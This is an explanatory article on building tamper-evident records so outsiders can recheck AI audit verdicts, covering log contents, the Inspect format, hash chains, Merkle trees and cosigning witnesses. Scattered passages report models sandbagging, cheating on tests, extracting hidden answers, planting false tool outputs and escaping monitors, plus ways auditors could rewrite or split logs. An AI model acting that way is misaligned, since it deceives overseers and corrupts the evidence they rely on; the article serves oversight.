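# Tamper-evident audit records for rechecking AI audits

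## What an audit record is and why a verdict may need rechecking

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, that ends in a stated conclusion called the verdict. A verdict might be, for example, that a model cannot yet help an amateur build a weapon. The auditor is the person or organisation that conducts the examination, and the auditee is the system or company examined. The audit record is everything kept from the audit that bears on the verdict, including the plan, the test software, the grades and the notes on what the auditor left out. A record is tamper-evident when someone who checks it can detect a change made after recording, though this does not prevent the change.

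The idea of an audit record comes from accounting. Financial auditors have long kept working papers that set out which checks they made, what evidence they obtained and how they reached their opinion, so that a reviewer who took no part can follow the work. Regulators now prescribe much of what those papers must contain. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and others on claims about AI that outsiders can check, made an early case for similar records in AI. It defined an audit trail as "a traceable log of steps in system operation", possibly extended to design and testing, and cited the flight recorders of commercial aircraft as a precedent. It found that AI mostly lacked such trails. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) called on auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to repeat the approach and verify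 the results. It also reported that audits are usually done under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that public reports omit so much of the method that independent verification is nearly impossible.

### From a run to a verdict

In an invented example, an auditor wants to know whether a new model has a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer systems. The auditor runs the model once on each of 100 tasks and counts 12 successes. The danger threshold is 20%, so the verdict is "below threshold".

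An AI audit goes through several steps before it reaches a verdict. Each task has instructions, a starting environment and a definition of success. The evaluation harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, runs its tools and collects its answers. During a run, the model writes some reasoning and requests a tool, and the harness runs the tool and returns the output. These steps repeat until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. The transcript is the full sequence of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs from one run. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores the run. The auditor decides how to handle crashes, refusals and broken tasks, turns the scores into a rate, and compares that rate with the threshold to reach a conclusion.

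Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that the log should also record what the grader received, the rubric it applied and the decision it reached. They also point out that a model's instructions come from the task, the software around the model and the model's provider, so it can be hard to work out afterwards exactly what the model received.

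In the invented audit, eight wrong grades among the 88 failures would be enough to lower the failure rate to 20% and overturn the verdict.

### Where the auditor's judgement can fail

This can happen without anyone cheating. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark (a published set of tasks with a scoring rule) in which an AI agent handles an airline's customer service. They found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: nine contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share that 13 agents solved on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Part of this rise comes from how the tasks were selected, since the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed, and dropping such tasks raises any average. But an auditor who had attributed those failures to inability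 would have been wrong about their cause. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to suspect the task or the grader before the agent when an agent fails every one of many trials. The invented audit runs each task only once, so it cannot reveal such a pattern.

A grader can also fail to run. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) rechecked two public rankings of AI agents from their published files, without running a model. One was HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which uses the same airline benchmark. The benchmark computes a grade only when a conversation formally ends, and HAL's general-purpose agent often closed its conversations in a way that did not trigger that ending. The grader scored only 51% of that agent's runs, and HAL stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded those ungraded runs under the benchmark's rule, accuracy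 on the 41 tasks that involve the database rose from 30% to 43%. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, accuracy rose from 28% to 33%.

If the invented audit had the same fault and only 51 of its 100 runs had reached the grader, the 12 successes would be 24% of the graded runs. The other 49 runs might have succeeded less often, so this would not prove the model dangerous, but it would leave the "below threshold" verdict unsupported.

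Errors can also inflate scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with the benchmark had examples from that benchmark in its prompts, which the evaluators noticed only after they had finished evaluating it. In a danger test, an inflated score raises a false alarm, but a deflated score is worse for the public because it gives false reassurance, and it is also more convenient for the developer.

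The model itself may cause the mistake. In one case collected by Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions, and continued, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly". An auditor cannot distinguish this from ignorance by the score alone, but can do so from the transcript if the model reasons openly. Agents also cheat to get higher scores. *CheatBench* (2026) reports rates for nine agents, ranging from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and adding the instruction "Don't cheat!" did not reliably stop the cheating. On a test for danger, this kind of cheating tends to make a model look more dangerous than it is. Falsified records are a more awkward problem for an auditor. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's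 agents planted false tool outputs in over 7% of the transcripts it describes from the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face.

A verdict may also need rechecking because the auditor relied on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, an auditor works for a few weeks, takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment. An audit at the next level takes months and rests mainly on direct evidence; it can catch cherry-picked results, though not sophisticated fraud. Only the highest level is meant to expose selective disclosure by a determined deceiver, and they judge it infeasible today. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, relied partly on OpenAI's word in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress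 Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased METR's confidence that the measurements were not misleading. Asking was sensible, but the answers came from the party with the most to gain.

Money and access can influence an auditor's final decisions about what to exclude and how to word the result. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may slide into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Refusing payment does not remove the pressure, because an auditor who needs access to the next model has a reason to be lenient on this one. This argument rests on incentives and on experience in other industries, which seems enough to justify checking. Selective reporting is also very easy. Suppose the auditor had run 110 tasks, counted 22 successes and then discarded ten of the successes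 as faulty. The published result would be the same 12 out of 100, although the original result was 22 out of 110, or exactly 20%.

Finally, auditors increasingly have AI models read the transcripts for them, and those readers can share the auditee's blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, put this into a formula. If each of two readers misses a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation ρ, then both miss it with probability

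*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If each reader misses 10% of faults (*p*), two independent readers both miss 1% of them. If the readers' misses are correlated with ρ at 0.44, both miss about 5%. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive 0.44 from an earlier finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. The derivation treats *n* judges as equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Those judges were scoring generated text rather than conducting audits, and Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer indicative only. An AI reader might also mislead on purpose. The news site Platformer reported that METR could not rule this out for the OpenAI model it used to read the Hugging Face transcripts.

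### Five properties of a record

To judge what a record can support, someone rechecking a verdict needs to distinguish five properties that people often confuse. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was made, and authenticity if it comes from the source it names. Completeness means that every record that should exist is present. Truth means that the events happened as recorded. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the procedure gets the same result. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* separates a narrow sense of reproducibility, in which the same starting conditions give the same result, from a broad one, in which the finding also holds in other settings.

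Cryptography helps directly with integrity and authenticity. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. So if an auditor gives an outsider the hash of a transcript today, the outsider can tell if the auditor swaps the transcript next month.

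A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a file and a secret key. The signer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. The check doesn't show whether the file's contents are accurate, and anyone who steals the secret key can produce equally valid signatures.

A record can have integrity without being authentic, complete, accurate or reproducible. Suppose an audit consists of 100 runs, and an employee of the developer invents 99 transcripts, puts the auditor's name on them and sends a hash of the whole file to a newspaper the same afternoon. A year later the hash still matches, so the file has integrity. But the auditor did not make it, one run is missing, the events never happened, and anyone who runs the model will get different results. If the newspaper had required the auditor's signature,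 it would have caught the false name, but the other faults would still have gone undetected if a gullible auditor had signed the file.

A hash can match a record that was wrong when it was made. The grader in the airline benchmark works out the right answer by carrying out the correct actions in the same environment that the agent used, and HAL's files listed those actions as the agent's own. Liu found this error in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record listed the full correct sequence as the agent's actions. HAL has since published warnings but left the archives unchanged, so a hash taken before Liu reported the fault would still match. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of web pages in which 74 readings had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the reading software. A hash of such a reading is correct but covers only the beginning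 of the page. *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for sealed logs, has the same limitation because it assumes honest recording at the moment of capture.

A record can also be accurate without being tamper-evident. An auditor's handwritten notes may be entirely accurate, but a year later nobody can show that they are the original ones.

### What an outsider would ask to see

A sceptic who reads "below threshold" should spend more time on the 88 failures than on the 12 successes, because missed successes are what could overturn the verdict. The requests would run roughly as follows:

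- the 100 tasks with their definitions of success, and every task that the auditor dropped, with the reason;
- evidence that the threshold stood at 20% before the runs began;
- the exact versions and settings of the model and the harness, and grounds for believing that the developer released the same model;
- all 100 transcripts, plus a list of runs that the auditor started and abandoned;
- for each failure, whether a grader ran, what it received and why it failed the run;
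- the names of any AI models that read the transcripts, and the portion that a person checked;
- who paid, who set the scope, and what the developer could strike out before publication;
- a dated hash of these files, held by someone whom neither the auditor nor the developer controls.

Developers can also meet such requests without full publication. Kirgis and colleagues propose redaction and gated access, which would let an independent evaluator read transcripts that the developer will not make public.

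## What the record must contain

### The log of a single run

Kirgis and colleagues compare the log of an agent's run to a sandwich, with the execution loop between the inputs and the outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task and its constraints, the tools, the stopping conditions and any standing instructions to the model. The execution loop is the repeated cycle of reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. The cycle may repeat a handful of times or thousands, and some runs branch into sub-agents that work in parallel. The outputs are the final submission and its grading.

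Readers need different parts of the log for different questions. The loop alone is enough to check whether the model ever did something impressive. To check whether the model cheated, a reader also needs the inputs, because they contain the rules it was given.

Most published results give only a pass or a fail for each task. Kirgis and colleagues argue that such scores cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. Anyone who decides to release an agent based on its score assumes that the score reflects ability, that the ability carries over to real use, and that the agent does nothing harmful along the way. Any of these assumptions can be false without changing the score. An agent may pass a coding task by copying the fix from a later version of the project. An agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of the code. On the airline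 benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about equally, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy. That comparison covers only 13 tasks, though the gap is large.

Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfectly built test would make logs unnecessary in theory, but they think agents on long tasks will keep finding shortcuts that designers did not foresee. They also consider the objection that "a win is a win". This has some force in a test for dangerous capabilities, since a model that breaks into a system by an unplanned route has still broken in, but much less if the model found the answer in a blog post, as some agents have done in hacking exercises. Both cases produce the same score, so telling them apart requires the log.

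### From the plan to the final wording

A verdict also depends on decisions the auditor makes before the first run and after the last. The earliest document is the evaluation plan, which fixes the tasks, the number of runs, the threshold and the rules for leaving runs out. Without a dated copy, nobody can tell whether the auditor in the invented example chose the 20% threshold before or after seeing 12 successes.

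The plan must also specify how the auditor will compare the two numbers. A hundred runs give only an estimate of the model's success rate, so a careful auditor might require the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, and not just the 12% itself, to fall below 20%. Wilson's formula, a common way to compute that interval, puts the upper end at 19.8%, while the more conservative Clopper–Pearson formula puts it just above 20%. An auditor who chooses the formula after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the model meets the requirement.

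The record must also state the exact version of the model and its settings, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the verdict applies to the model on sale. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to both the final version and a "railfree" one, so the product's name alone does not identify what METR ran. Leaving settings unspecified causes a similar problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains an open-source evaluation harness called Inspect. UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a chapter of Inspect's manual, lists each model's default reasoning effort, which is high for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If the auditor relies on a default and the provider later changes it, a reader may never learn which setting produced the result.

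A reader can investigate whether the setup caused a failure if the record contains the harness code, the prompts, the tools and an image of the environment (a copy of the software and files on the test machine). Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. Small details can matter too. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a flaw in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed only later. The record should also include the harness version. UK AISI lists a bug fix in Inspect that stops an agent's commands from bypassing transcript recording, so a transcript from an older version may omit some of the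 agent's actions.

The full transcript shows how the model reached each result. In the invented audit, a reader needs it to find out whether the 88 failures happened because the model couldn't do the task, refused to, had a broken tool or ran out of budget. Timestamps show the order of events when several agents work at once, and help determine whether a run ended because time ran out.

The record must contain the grader's input, rubric and decision so that a reader can check whether each grade was right, given what the model submitted. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, which led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

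The auditor must also keep the runs that crashed and those it stopped or threw out, along with a declared scope stating what finished and what the auditor excluded. Dubois and colleagues list removing incomplete runs among the usual preparations for analysing logs. That makes sense when a researcher is looking for patterns, but a reader who receives only the cleaned set cannot tell whether the removals changed the verdict.

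METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large such a change can be. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same type of agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. All three come from the same runs, so a reader given only one of them would also need the flagged attempts and the rule for handling them to judge it.

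The analysis code turns the individual scores into the published rate. With the code and the scores, a reader can repeat the arithmetic, see which interval formula the auditor used, and find mistakes that would not appear in any transcript.

The auditor's notes, drafts and correspondence help a reader judge whether the published conclusion is the auditor's own. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the resulting post. METR warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions or tone, but a reader cannot check this without the draft METR sent to OpenAI and the edits OpenAI requested.

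A list of redactions is a partial substitute. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was removed from METR's earlier report on GPT-5: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts of reasoning, and context about an interim report. Readers of such a list know what kind of evidence is missing, but not whether it mattered. Some of the pressure on wording comes from the auditor itself. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges trying not to invite comparisons between companies, and readers would need the drafts to see what it removed for that reason.

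Notes may also be the only record of some evidence. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the non-public evidence included key employees' spoken answers in interviews. Unless someone writes such answers down, nobody can later check what the auditor relied on.

### What an Inspect log holds

Inspect writes a log file for each test it runs, even if an error or the user interrupts the test. Its manual calls the whole test a "task" and each item in it a "sample", so the invented audit could be one Inspect log with 100 samples. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference for the format, sets out these top-level fields:

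| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `version`, `location`, `etag` | The version of the file format, the place the file came from, and a tag from Amazon's storage service |
| `status`, `error` | Whether the test started, succeeded, stopped on an error or ended in cancellation, with the error message |
| `eval` | The test's name, version and arguments; the dataset's name and sample identifiers; the model's name and settings; limits, graders, software versions, code revision and creation time |
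| `plan` | The software steps that take the model through each sample (not the auditor's evaluation plan) |
| `results` | Counts of planned, completed, graded and ungraded samples, and the overall scores |
| `stats` | Start and end times, and the number of tokens (units of text) that the models used |
| `samples` | The full entry for each sample |
| `reductions` | Combined scores when the model tries each sample several times |
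| `config_updates` | Changes to settings during the run, with author, time and reason |
| `log_updates`, `tags`, `metadata` | Labels and free-form notes, with a history of later edits |
| `invalidated` | Whether anyone has marked samples as invalid |

Most of the evidence is in `samples`. Each entry has the input, the target answer, the conversation, the final output, the scores, the start and end times, any error, and any limit that halted the run. It also has a list of events. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* describes the event types. A model event records the messages and tools the model received, its settings, its output, and whether that output came from a cache of earlier responses. A tool event records the function called, its arguments, and its result. Other events cover grades, approvals of tool calls, and commands run in the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent works.

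Some of these fields could reveal faults that a score alone would not show. In HAL, a grader ran on only 51% of an agent's runs, and the count of ungraded samples could have drawn attention to this. The `model_fallbacks` field lists each time a different model answered in place of the one under test.

The log also omits some information. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect keeps raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. An auditor who wants the rest has to switch on full logging. Sandbox events cut inputs and outputs to 100 lines. When Inspect retries a sample after an error, the entry for that error keeps only the events from the last model call onward, which may be much less than the full attempt. Retrying the whole test creates a new file and reuses completed samples where it can, so a reader also needs the old file.

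The format itself also has gaps. It records the model's name but has no field for a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or of the environment image. An auditor who reaches the model over the internet could not hash the weights and would need the developer to supply the hash. The format records the exact revision of the test code and whether there were uncommitted changes, but not the changes themselves, so a reader may know that the code could have differed from that revision but not how. It also has no dedicated place for a danger threshold, a verdict, the auditor's drafts or the developer's requests, though somebody could put these in the free-form notes.

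Inspect lets an auditor correct a score after the run and keeps the old score, along with the editor's name, the time and the reason. UK AISI's *inspect log* also lists commands that exclude samples from a finished log's results or score them as empty attempts. The edit history is useful among honest colleagues, but the editor supplies the name, and the format has no field for a digital signature. Anyone who can write to the file can also change it with other software without adding to the history.

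A shared format makes outside review easier. Transluce's *Inspect* describes an importer that loads these logs into Docent, a separate review tool, so a reviewer does not have to depend on the auditor's software.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

Inspect can store only the reasoning that the model's provider returns, which may be the full text, a summary, or encrypted text, depending on the model. AWS's *ReasoningContentBlockDelta*, a technical reference for Amazon's cloud service, describes a field for reasoning that the provider has encrypted "for safety reasons" and a token that verifies that the model generated the reasoning text. Even with the token, a reviewer cannot read an encrypted passage without the key.

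A reviewer who has only a summary of the model's reasoning cannot detect what it omits. Suppose that in one of the 88 failures the model wrote that it should answer wrongly to avoid attention, and the summary reads, "The model weighed several approaches and chose one." A suspicious remark in a summary is still a reason to investigate, but the absence of one means little. The reviewer cannot properly test whether the model failed on purpose, whether it recognised that it was in a test, or whether the summary is faithful. These questions matter directly to a "below threshold" verdict. In METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming strategically.

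The loss is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitors that see only a model's actions and outputs do far worse than monitors that read its reasoning, but that comparison does not test summaries. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) comes closer. METR gave an agent an ordinary task and a secret side task, then asked a monitor model to spot the side task in the transcript. It set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger it. When GPT-5 completed the side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without seeing its reasoning and 80% with the raw reasoning text. METR's own summary of the work reports a larger gain of over 50 percentage points, so the exact size is uncertain.

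Access to the reasoning made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had only summaries. The summaries may have omitted what the monitors needed, but METR points out that monitors already caught Sonnet very often without any reasoning, which left little room for improvement. The two models' results also covered different sets of runs, and the experiment had only six main tasks and nine side tasks. A better test would give the same monitor both the raw and the summarised reasoning from the same runs.

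Even raw reasoning is an incomplete account of how a model reached its answer, and it is less trustworthy if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. METR credited OpenAI for not training against the reasoning, since such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. An audit record should therefore include the developer's statement on whether it has trained the model in this way, and mark each passage of reasoning as raw, summarised, encrypted or missing.

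### The records of the invented audit

Suppose that three runs in the invented audit crashed when the test machine failed, and the auditor repeated them, which makes 103 runs in all. The complete record would then contain:

- **Plan**, dated before the first run: the 100 tasks, one completed run each, the 20% threshold, Wilson's formula for the upper limit, and a rule that the auditor repeats a run only if the test machine fails.
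- **Model details**: the exact version, a hash of the weights from the developer, the reasoning setting, the token limit, the state of the safeguards, and the developer's signed statement that it released the same version.
- **Test setup**: the harness code and its version, every prompt, the tool definitions and an image of each task's environment.
- **Transcripts**: all 103, with a time on every step and a label on every passage of reasoning.
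- **Grading files**: the grader's input, rubric and decision for each of the 100 completed runs, with 12 passes and 88 failures.
- **Exclusions**: the three crashed runs, their error messages and the name of the person who decided to repeat them, plus any tasks that the auditor dropped beforehand and why.
- **Analysis code**: the script that reads the 100 grades and prints a rate of 12% with an upper limit of 19.8%.
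- **Notes and drafts**: comments on the transcripts, notes of interviews with the developer's staff, and every draft of the report.
- **Requests from the developer**: one to delete a passage on how the safeguards work, which the auditor accepted, and one to change "below threshold" to "far below threshold", which it refused.
- **Verdict**: the final report, with its date and the names of the people who approved it.

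## How cryptography reveals later changes to a record

### Committing to a plan in advance

An auditor needs to show that the evaluation plan existed before the first run, but if the plan were published that early, the developer could read the tasks and train the model on them. The auditor can instead publish a commitment before the first run, which is a short value that fixes the plan's content without revealing it. After the last run, the auditor publishes the plan itself, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment.

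A plain hash is a safe commitment only if nobody can guess what went into it. Suppose the auditor commits to the threshold alone by hashing the text "20%". Anyone can hash every whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which of the 101 results matches. With a grade of pass or fail, two attempts are enough. The usual remedy is to add a random value *r*, called a salt, to the message *m* before hashing:

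*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

Here H is the hash function and *c* is the commitment. If *r* is 32 random bytes, someone testing a guess about *m* would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of *r*, which is far beyond any computer. After the runs, the auditor publishes *r* and *m*, and anyone can recompute *c*. The auditor can't switch to a threshold of 25% then, because this would take a second pair of values with the same hash. The salt *r* must have a fixed length. Otherwise, an auditor whose salt ended in "1" and whose message was "5%" could move the "1" from the salt to the message and claim to have committed to "15%".

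An auditor can abuse commitments by publishing one to a 20% threshold and another to a 10% threshold, then opening whichever suits the result and never mentioning the other. An auditor can also claim to have lost the salt. Readers therefore need to see every commitment the auditor made for the audit, which is a good reason to keep them all in one public list.

### Hash chains

An audit produces hundreds of documents, and a hash chain ties them together in order. If *x*ᵢ is the record in position *i*, each link is

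*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ)

with some agreed starting value such as a row of zeros. Each link includes the one before it, so the last link depends on every record and on their order. In the invented audit, *h*₁₀₀ fixes the transcripts of all 100 completed runs in 32 bytes. If the auditor deletes a transcript, swaps two of them or changes one character, the chain no longer ends in the same value.

However, the person who keeps the chain can also rebuild it. To turn the success in run 40 into a failure, the auditor would edit that transcript and recompute *h*₄₀ and the 60 links after it, which takes a computer well under a second. Readers can't detect the change from the new chain alone, because it is as valid as the old one, but they will notice immediately if they already hold the old *h*₁₀₀.

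Checking a long hash chain can also require a lot of data. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) considered a log of 80 million events. To prove that a randomly chosen event is in such a log, the keeper of a hash chain must send an average of 40 million hashes, about 800 MB, because the reader has to follow every link from the event to the end. The tree they proposed instead needs about 3 KB. The difference hardly matters for 100 transcripts, whose hashes total 3,200 bytes. It starts to matter if the auditor logs every step of every run, or if many auditors share one log.

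### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, called the root, is left. With four transcripts, the keeper does the following:

1. Hash each transcript, which gives *L*₁ = H(0, *x*₁) and likewise *L*₂, *L*₃ and *L*₄.
2. Hash these in pairs, which gives *A* = H(1, *L*₁, *L*₂) and *B* = H(1, *L*₃, *L*₄).
3. Hash the two results, which gives the root, H(1, *A*, *B*).

The 0 and the 1 mark whether the input is a record or a pair of hashes. Without them, someone could join *L*₁ and *L*₂ and pass the result off as a transcript, because it would hash to *A*.

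An inclusion proof shows that a particular record is in the tree. To prove that *x*₃ is there, the keeper sends *x*₃, *L*₄ and *A*. The reader computes *L*₃ from *x*₃, then *B* from *L*₃ and *L*₄, then the root from *A* and *B*, and compares this root with the one received earlier. If the keeper has altered *x*₃, they cannot supply values of *L*₄ and *A* that produce the old root unless they can find two inputs with the same hash.

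An inclusion proof grows by one hash each time the number of records doubles. For 100 transcripts, it needs at most seven 32-byte hashes, or 224 bytes. For a million records, it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The auditor can therefore show a regulator one transcript and prove that it belongs to the record without handing over the other 99. But the proof contains hashes of neighbouring records, so someone could guess a short one, such as a grade, in the same way as the unsalted threshold. To prevent this, each position in the tree should hold a salted commitment to its record.

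A consistency proof shows that a later version of the tree contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. The easiest case is a tree that has grown from 64 transcripts to 100. If the keeper always fills the tree from left to right, the old root is now the left half of the new tree. The keeper sends one hash, *S*, which covers transcripts 65 to 100, and the reader checks that

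new root = H(1, old root, *S*).

If this holds, the first 64 transcripts are the same as before. When the old number of transcripts is not a power of two, the old root is not a single hash in the new tree, so the keeper sends enough hashes to rebuild both roots. If the record grows from 50 transcripts to 100, the keeper needs to send seven hashes. The reader combines three of them into the old root and all seven into the new one.

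Even legitimate corrections have to leave earlier records unchanged. If the auditor finds that a broken tool caused one of the failures, they should add the corrected grade as a new record at the end and keep the old one. If they edit the old grade in place, the consistency proof fails, and a reader cannot tell whether the change was honest.

Crosby and Wallach also found a way to let readers search a log without trusting the keeper's answer. Each record carries a label, and each point in the tree carries a summary of the labels below it, which is included in the hashes. In their example, the label marks an event as important. The keeper can then return all the important events and prove that no other event in the log has that label, because the summary of every branch left out shows that it contains none. The summary can be any fixed calculation. In the invented audit it could be a sum,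 with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that the root would commit the auditor to 12 successes in 100 records. This only works if the labels were right when the records were added, and it can't reveal a run that was never logged.

Tamper-evident logging requires little computation. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when another machine handled the signatures. At the slower rate, logging an audit with a million steps would take less than ten minutes of computing time.

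### Why the root must leave the keeper's hands

A keeper who alone holds the root can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. Crosby and Wallach therefore treat outside checking as part of the definition of a tamper-evident log. If the keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, the keeper can freely change whatever that root covers. They assume that the keeper is untrustworthy from the beginning, and that at least one of the outsiders who check the log is honest. (They call these outsiders auditors, but here that word means the person who examines the AI system.)

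They suggest that outsiders can save work by checking a random selection of roots, since a keeper who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught. If outsiders check one root in ten, a keeper who tampers 50 times escapes with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a keeper who tampers once escapes 90% of the time, and in the invented audit a single edit that alters eight grades would change the verdict. An audit produces few roots, so outsiders may as well check all of them.

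A root reveals only changes made after the auditor hands it over, so a root handed over only at the end of an audit reveals no changes made before then. An auditor who publishes a root every evening can still rewrite that day's transcripts undetected until the evening, but not the previous day's.

A subtler attack is to keep two logs. Suppose the auditor shows the public a log with 12 successes and shows the developer another with 20. Each log has its own root and valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so neither reader can find anything wrong alone. Researchers on transparency logs call this a split view, or equivocation. The readers can expose it by comparing roots. If the auditor has signed two different roots for a log of 100 records, anyone can verify the signatures, and together they prove misconduct. If the two logs have different lengths, the readers can ask for a consistency proof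 between them, which the auditor can't produce. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers routinely share roots with one another, or that the log's keeper publish each root where everybody will see the same one.

### Witnesses

Readers often don't know one another, so a witness compares versions of the log for them. *tlog cosignature*, a technical specification for such witnesses, has the log's keeper sign a short note, called a checkpoint, that gives the log's name, the number of records and the root. A witness keeps the last checkpoint it signed for that log. When a new one arrives, the witness requests a consistency proof between the two and adds its own signature, called a cosignature, only if the proof is valid. A reader who finds enough cosignatures on a checkpoint can trust inclusion proofs against it without contacting anyone.

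In 2022, participants on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source log for signed hashes, discussed what a cosignature proves. One held that a single cosignature describes only the state of the witness. Another replied that a pair of cosignatures also shows that the log still has every record under the smaller checkpoint when it reaches the larger one. Someone who rechecks an audit years later should therefore ask for the whole series of cosigned checkpoints.

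The number of cosignatures a reader should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are *n* witnesses and a reader requires *k* cosignatures, any two sets of *k* witnesses have at least 2*k* − *n* members in common. An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions, so a keeper needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses to get both versions cosigned. With five witnesses and three required cosignatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. If four are required, the keeper needs at least three dishonest witnesses, but two offline witnesses will stop the auditor from publishing a valid checkpoint.

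Sensible witnesses for an AI audit would be organisations with different interests, such as a regulator, a university and a rival auditor. Confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse them, since a witness receives a root and a few hashes but never sees a transcript. It does learn how many records there are and when they arrived. Because the witness never sees the transcripts, its cosignature doesn't show whether a transcript is true or a grade is right.

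Auditors could also act as witnesses for one another. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) proposed that machines send each other the latest link of their hash chains and write what they receive into their own logs. To alter an old record without being noticed, someone would then also have to alter the logs of every machine that had received a later link.

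### Certificate Transparency

The best-known system of this kind, Certificate Transparency, protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank, it relies on a certificate, a signed file in which a company called a certification authority vouches for the bank's public key. A certification authority that is dishonest or hacked may issue a false certificate in the bank's name that the bank never sees. Certificate Transparency puts certificates into public logs, where the bank and anyone else can look for false ones. These logs use Merkle trees like those of Crosby and Wallach, as Nordberg pointed out in *Auditable logs?* (2014).

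*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, describes how browsers should eventually refuse any certificate that does not appear in a log. This would force certificate authorities to log everything they issue. AI audits have no equivalent incentive, so a developer can cite a favourable verdict in a press release whether or not the auditor ever logged a root. A regulator or a large customer could create the same pressure by ignoring any verdict without a cosigned root from before the verdict's publication.

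Browsers need to load pages quickly, so much of the checking in Certificate Transparency happens after a page loads, when a false certificate may already have done damage. An attacker who controls the victim's internet connection can also block access to honest logs. Cosignatures help with both problems because they are sent with the checkpoint and the browser can verify them offline. Delayed checking matters less for audits, because someone deciding whether to believe a report on a dangerous capability usually has days or weeks to compare roots.

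### Proving when a record existed

Witnesses can also help date a record, because a cosignature includes the time it was made. In an older method, trusted timestamping, the auditor sends a hash of the record to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time, signs both and returns the result. The authority never sees the record itself. But readers have to trust the authority, because it could sign a false date, as could anyone who stole its key.

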